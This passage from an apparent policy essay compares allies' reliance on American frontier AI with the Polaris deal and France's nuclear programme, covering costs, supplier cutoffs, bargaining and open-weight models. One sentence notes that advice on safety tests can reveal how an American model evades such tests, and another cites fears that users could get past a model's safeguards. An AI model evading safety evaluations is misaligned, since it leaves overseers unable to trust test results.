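3. From 1965 to 1970 France committed about a fifth of its defence budget to strategic nuclear forces. A fifth of the 2026 budget is about $13 billion.
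4. At that level of sacrifice, the effort would need 125 / 13 = nine or ten countries paying as much as France.

France alone could not develop frontier AI the way it developed its bomb, but a large group of allies could attempt it with about the same effort. They would then face the problem that de Gaulle saw in the multilateral force. If ten governments own a model, they must agree on who may use it and for what, so none of them has the independence that France got from its own bomb.

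The estimate could also prove too low. Groupe d'études géopolitiques estimated that training costs grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If a frontier training run costs 1 unit in the first year, runs in the next three years cost about 2.4, 5.8 and 13.8 units. The total is about 23 units, nearly six times the 4 units a government would set aside if it expected the first year's cost to hold. French nuclear planners also underestimated costs in the 1960s, though by less.

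Other writers doubt that the money would be well spent. Chatham House advises middle powers to invest in skills, research and specialised parts of the supply chain, as Taiwan did with computer chips. Puel (2026), in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, seeks a middle course between total sovereignty, which he considers an illusion, and becoming a vassal. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, would have Europe leave the frontier race and concentrate on the most useful models, which need not be the most powerful.

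Caudron argues in part that no superpower could use AI for military or economic domination without bringing down the whole world order. This is a weak reason to rely on American AI, because the June shutdown cut foreign customers off from the models they had chosen without doing any such damage. His point about usefulness is stronger, since many hospitals, companies and government offices can work well with last year's model.

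AI buyers have an advantage that Britain lacked at Nassau, because they can choose among several American companies, while Polaris had only one seller. Ifri (2025) argues that competition forces these companies to offer European firms better terms. Competition lowers the price but gives buyers little protection against the US government, which can impose controls on all the companies.

### How quickly a supplier can cut off an ally

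Once the United States had delivered a Polaris missile, Britain could keep it aboard a submarine and fire it without American consent. A hosted AI model, by contrast, stays on the supplier's computers and the customer sends it questions over the internet, so the supplier can refuse further questions at any time.

| What the ally has | What the supplier can stop | When the ally notices |
|---|---|---|
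| Polaris missiles | Replacements and spare parts | Probably after years |
| A hosted American model | All use of the model | The same day |
| American chips in its own data centres | New chips and support | As the chips age or demand grows |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Later versions | As newer models overtake it |

An ally that relies on hosted AI models has less independence than Britain gained from the Polaris deal of 1962. Britain could order a Polaris launch itself, and the nearest equivalent in AI is control over running the model. Hosted access is closer to the American missiles of 1958, which Britain could not launch alone.

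The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the June order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to plan how to keep their businesses running. Using several suppliers would have helped in June because the order covered only two models from one company. The September request covered two companies, and under a ban on all American frontier models, customers could switch only to models from other countries.

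Military users have the most to lose from relying on foreign AI. Tech Policy Press warns that middle powers are building it into their armed forces, often without adequate protection against losing access. It also reports that the war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, brought the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. National computing capacity would protect an ally from an American order to cut off access, but missiles could still destroy it. Large data centres resemble France's silos more than its submarines, since they are hard to hide and cannot move.

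### Bargaining power and later cooperation

Britain got the most help from the United States when it had its own warhead work to offer. The AI Security Institute gives Britain something to trade today, because companies want skilled outsiders to find faults in their models. Anthropic mentioned the institute's tests when it defended Fable 5's safeguards in June.

That contribution did not spare Britain from the shutdown or prevent the September request three months later, partly because Britain had something to offer the companies, while the US government made the decisions. The warhead exchange also had a firmer basis, since neither country could end it without a year's notice. A similar notice period for AI would give an ally time to prepare a substitute. The president could still break the promise, but would have to do so openly.

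Allies can also bargain as customers. Brookings proposes that middle powers make binding commitments to buy from each other's suppliers, to give these companies steady income and enough users to grow. It warns that relying on American or Chinese AI could otherwise narrow a country's choices in defence, industry and politics, even while its formal sovereignty seemed untouched.

France's history suggests that a national AI developer could become valuable later even if it stayed behind the leader. An ally with a developer like Mistral could have results worth comparing with American ones, as the French warhead laboratories eventually did, particularly if its engineers had solved problems differently. But a good political relationship may matter more at first, as it did when the United States helped France with its missiles in the 1970s.

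Testing AI models is a cheaper way for an ally to acquire something to exchange. Britain's AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, an American-owned laboratory in London. The institute needs access to other developers' frontier models for this work, but it does not need to have its own.

### Negative guidance for AI

In 1973 American officials discussed helping France by criticising its warhead designs without handing over American ones. The United States could give similar help to an ally that was training its own AI model.

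Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, by running it through an enormous amount of data. A large run is expensive, so developers try out their plans on smaller models first. Some faults appear only at full size, and a company that has already trained larger models will have met more of them. The advice might work like this:

1. The ally's developer draws up several plans, with different data, model sizes or training methods, and tests them on small models.
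2. It shows the plans and results to an American expert with experience of larger runs.
3. The expert says which plans are likely to fail or waste computing, but provides no weights, code or data.
4. The developer drops those plans and chooses among the rest.

The same method would work for safety tests. An ally's institute could show an American expert how it tests whether a model will help with cyberattacks. The expert could say which of those tests a dangerous model might still pass, but the institute would have to devise better ones itself.

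Safety tests are a better place for American help to start than advice on training, which strengthens a competitor. Good tests in an ally's hands also protect Americans. Washington took a similar view of nuclear weapons and discussed safety with France while excluding warhead design. Limiting help to safety would be hard, though. The French used the safety talks to press for more help with missiles, and a comment on a safety test can reveal how an American model evades such tests.

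Finding someone to give the advice would also be harder. Foster was a government official who could draw on the results of government laboratories. Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for private companies, which would gain nothing by correcting a foreign competitor's mistake. The US government would have to persuade or pay them. The advice would lose its value sooner too, because a training method can become outdated much faster than a warhead design.

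AI has no close counterpart to Restricted Data, the legal category that made the legality of negative guidance on warheads so doubtful. The main secrets belong to companies, which can share them unless export controls forbid it. An open agreement on advice would therefore be easier to arrange than it was in 1973. Informal advice would be even harder to control than it was then, because researchers change employers and take their judgement with them.

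### Where the comparison fails

Kennedy could offer Polaris because the US Navy already bought it and the government controlled its sale. Frontier models belong to companies that want foreign customers. Anthropic opposed the June order, and it said in September that it was working to give international partners access to Mythos 5.1. Allies have supporters in the American AI industry, while France had none in the American nuclear laboratories. But a company can withhold a model for its own reasons, as Anthropic did in April, and an ally then has no treaty to appeal to.

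Nuclear weapons improved slowly enough that a latecomer's first weapons were still of some use. France took about nine years to put a missile submarine into service, and by then Soviet cities were no harder to destroy than before. If AI training costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, a frontier training run would cost about 2,600 times as much after nine years. Growth is unlikely to stay that fast for so long, but a country that started today and took nine years would still face a very different frontier from the one it had planned to reach.

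However, reaching a fixed level of ability becomes easier with time. Groupe d'études géopolitiques notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek improved its model design and training methods to get more out of its computing power. An ally could therefore match today's frontier later for much less money, which would be enough for some uses but not others. Gallois could argue that a small, outdated nuclear force still deterred, because even one bomb could destroy a city. An older AI model is also good enough for a translation service, but it may not be for a team defending a power grid against attackers with the newest model.

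The June shutdown also hit commercial users, which Polaris never had, because Anthropic had supplied Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. A government that cuts off an AI model harms its own exporters and gives every foreign customer a reason to look elsewhere, which should make it slower to do so. But the ally is risking its businesses as well as its defence. *Dependence Day?*, a note on the shutdown by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, treats it as a wake-up call for Europe, but concedes that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring large productivity gains yet.

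Open-weight models are the greatest difference between the nuclear case and AI. In 1962 France could buy a missile or develop one, and no third country offered finished designs to anyone who wanted them. Today an ally can download a capable model and run it on its own computers, and the developer cannot take it back. On the AI Security Institute's measure of hacking ability, an ally that lost access to all closed models would fall four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

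This route also makes an ally dependent on others. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them or come under orders from their government. Users may also distrust a model whose training they cannot inspect. Singapore has spread the supply risk by adapting both the American model LLaMA and the Chinese model Qwen in its SEA-LION programme, which Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend as an example. An ally still needs chips to run a model, so an American chip embargo would limit how much it could use one.

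Using an AI model can also help an ally build its own. Engineers can train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation, so a customer with enough access to a model can copy some of its abilities. Britain, by contrast, had Polaris for decades without learning how to produce it. American companies and officials therefore have a reason, which missile sellers did not have, to limit access to their models.

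### Offers to forgo frontier AI

Suppose the United States wanted to persuade one or more allies not to develop frontier AI, perhaps to limit the number of developers racing each other or to keep dangerous models in fewer hands. The obvious offer would be guaranteed access to American models.

De Gaulle's refusal of Polaris suggests that access alone would not satisfy an ally that wanted independence. The AI counterpart of a delivered missile would be a copy of the model running in the ally's own data centre, controlled by its own staff. Washington could then stop the updates but could not immediately switch the model off. Guaranteed chips and a long notice period would strengthen the offer.

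Such an offer creates a problem that Polaris did not, because the ally wants a model that nobody can recall and the seller may need to recall it for safety. The US government acted in June because it thought people could get past Fable 5's safeguards. It could not have withdrawn a copy that an ally controlled, and a thief might have stolen the weights from a foreign data centre. The two governments could agree that the ally would make emergency fixes itself, or that both would have to approve a shutdown. Washington might refuse the second arrangement because it would give the ally a veto.

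Kennedy's offer of Polaris also came late. Accepting it would have meant giving up much of the work that France had begun after earlier American refusals. An offer on AI would be most likely to succeed before the ally had built data centres, hired engineers and promised voters a national model. The events of June and September 2026 have already given supporters of national AI a good argument.

But France is an extreme case. West Germany, Italy and other NATO members accepted American protection and never built a bomb, and Britain gave up its own long-range missiles because buying American ones was cheaper. Governments that worry mainly about cost may well accept an offer that de Gaulle would have turned down. Frontier AI would cost a single country far more than the *force de frappe* cost France, so most allies have a strong reason to consider such an offer.

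Asking an ally for limits might also succeed where asking for a complete ban would not. Kennedy's second approach, in the summer of 1963, asked France to give up only some of its tests, and it interested the French foreign minister, though de Gaulle refused. An ally could keep its own developer and agree to test its models for dangerous abilities, protect their weights, or limit the size of its training runs. Washington could offer computing and advice in exchange. If the ally broke the agreement, Washington could stop helping, but as with France after 1964, it could not take back what the ally's engineers had learned.
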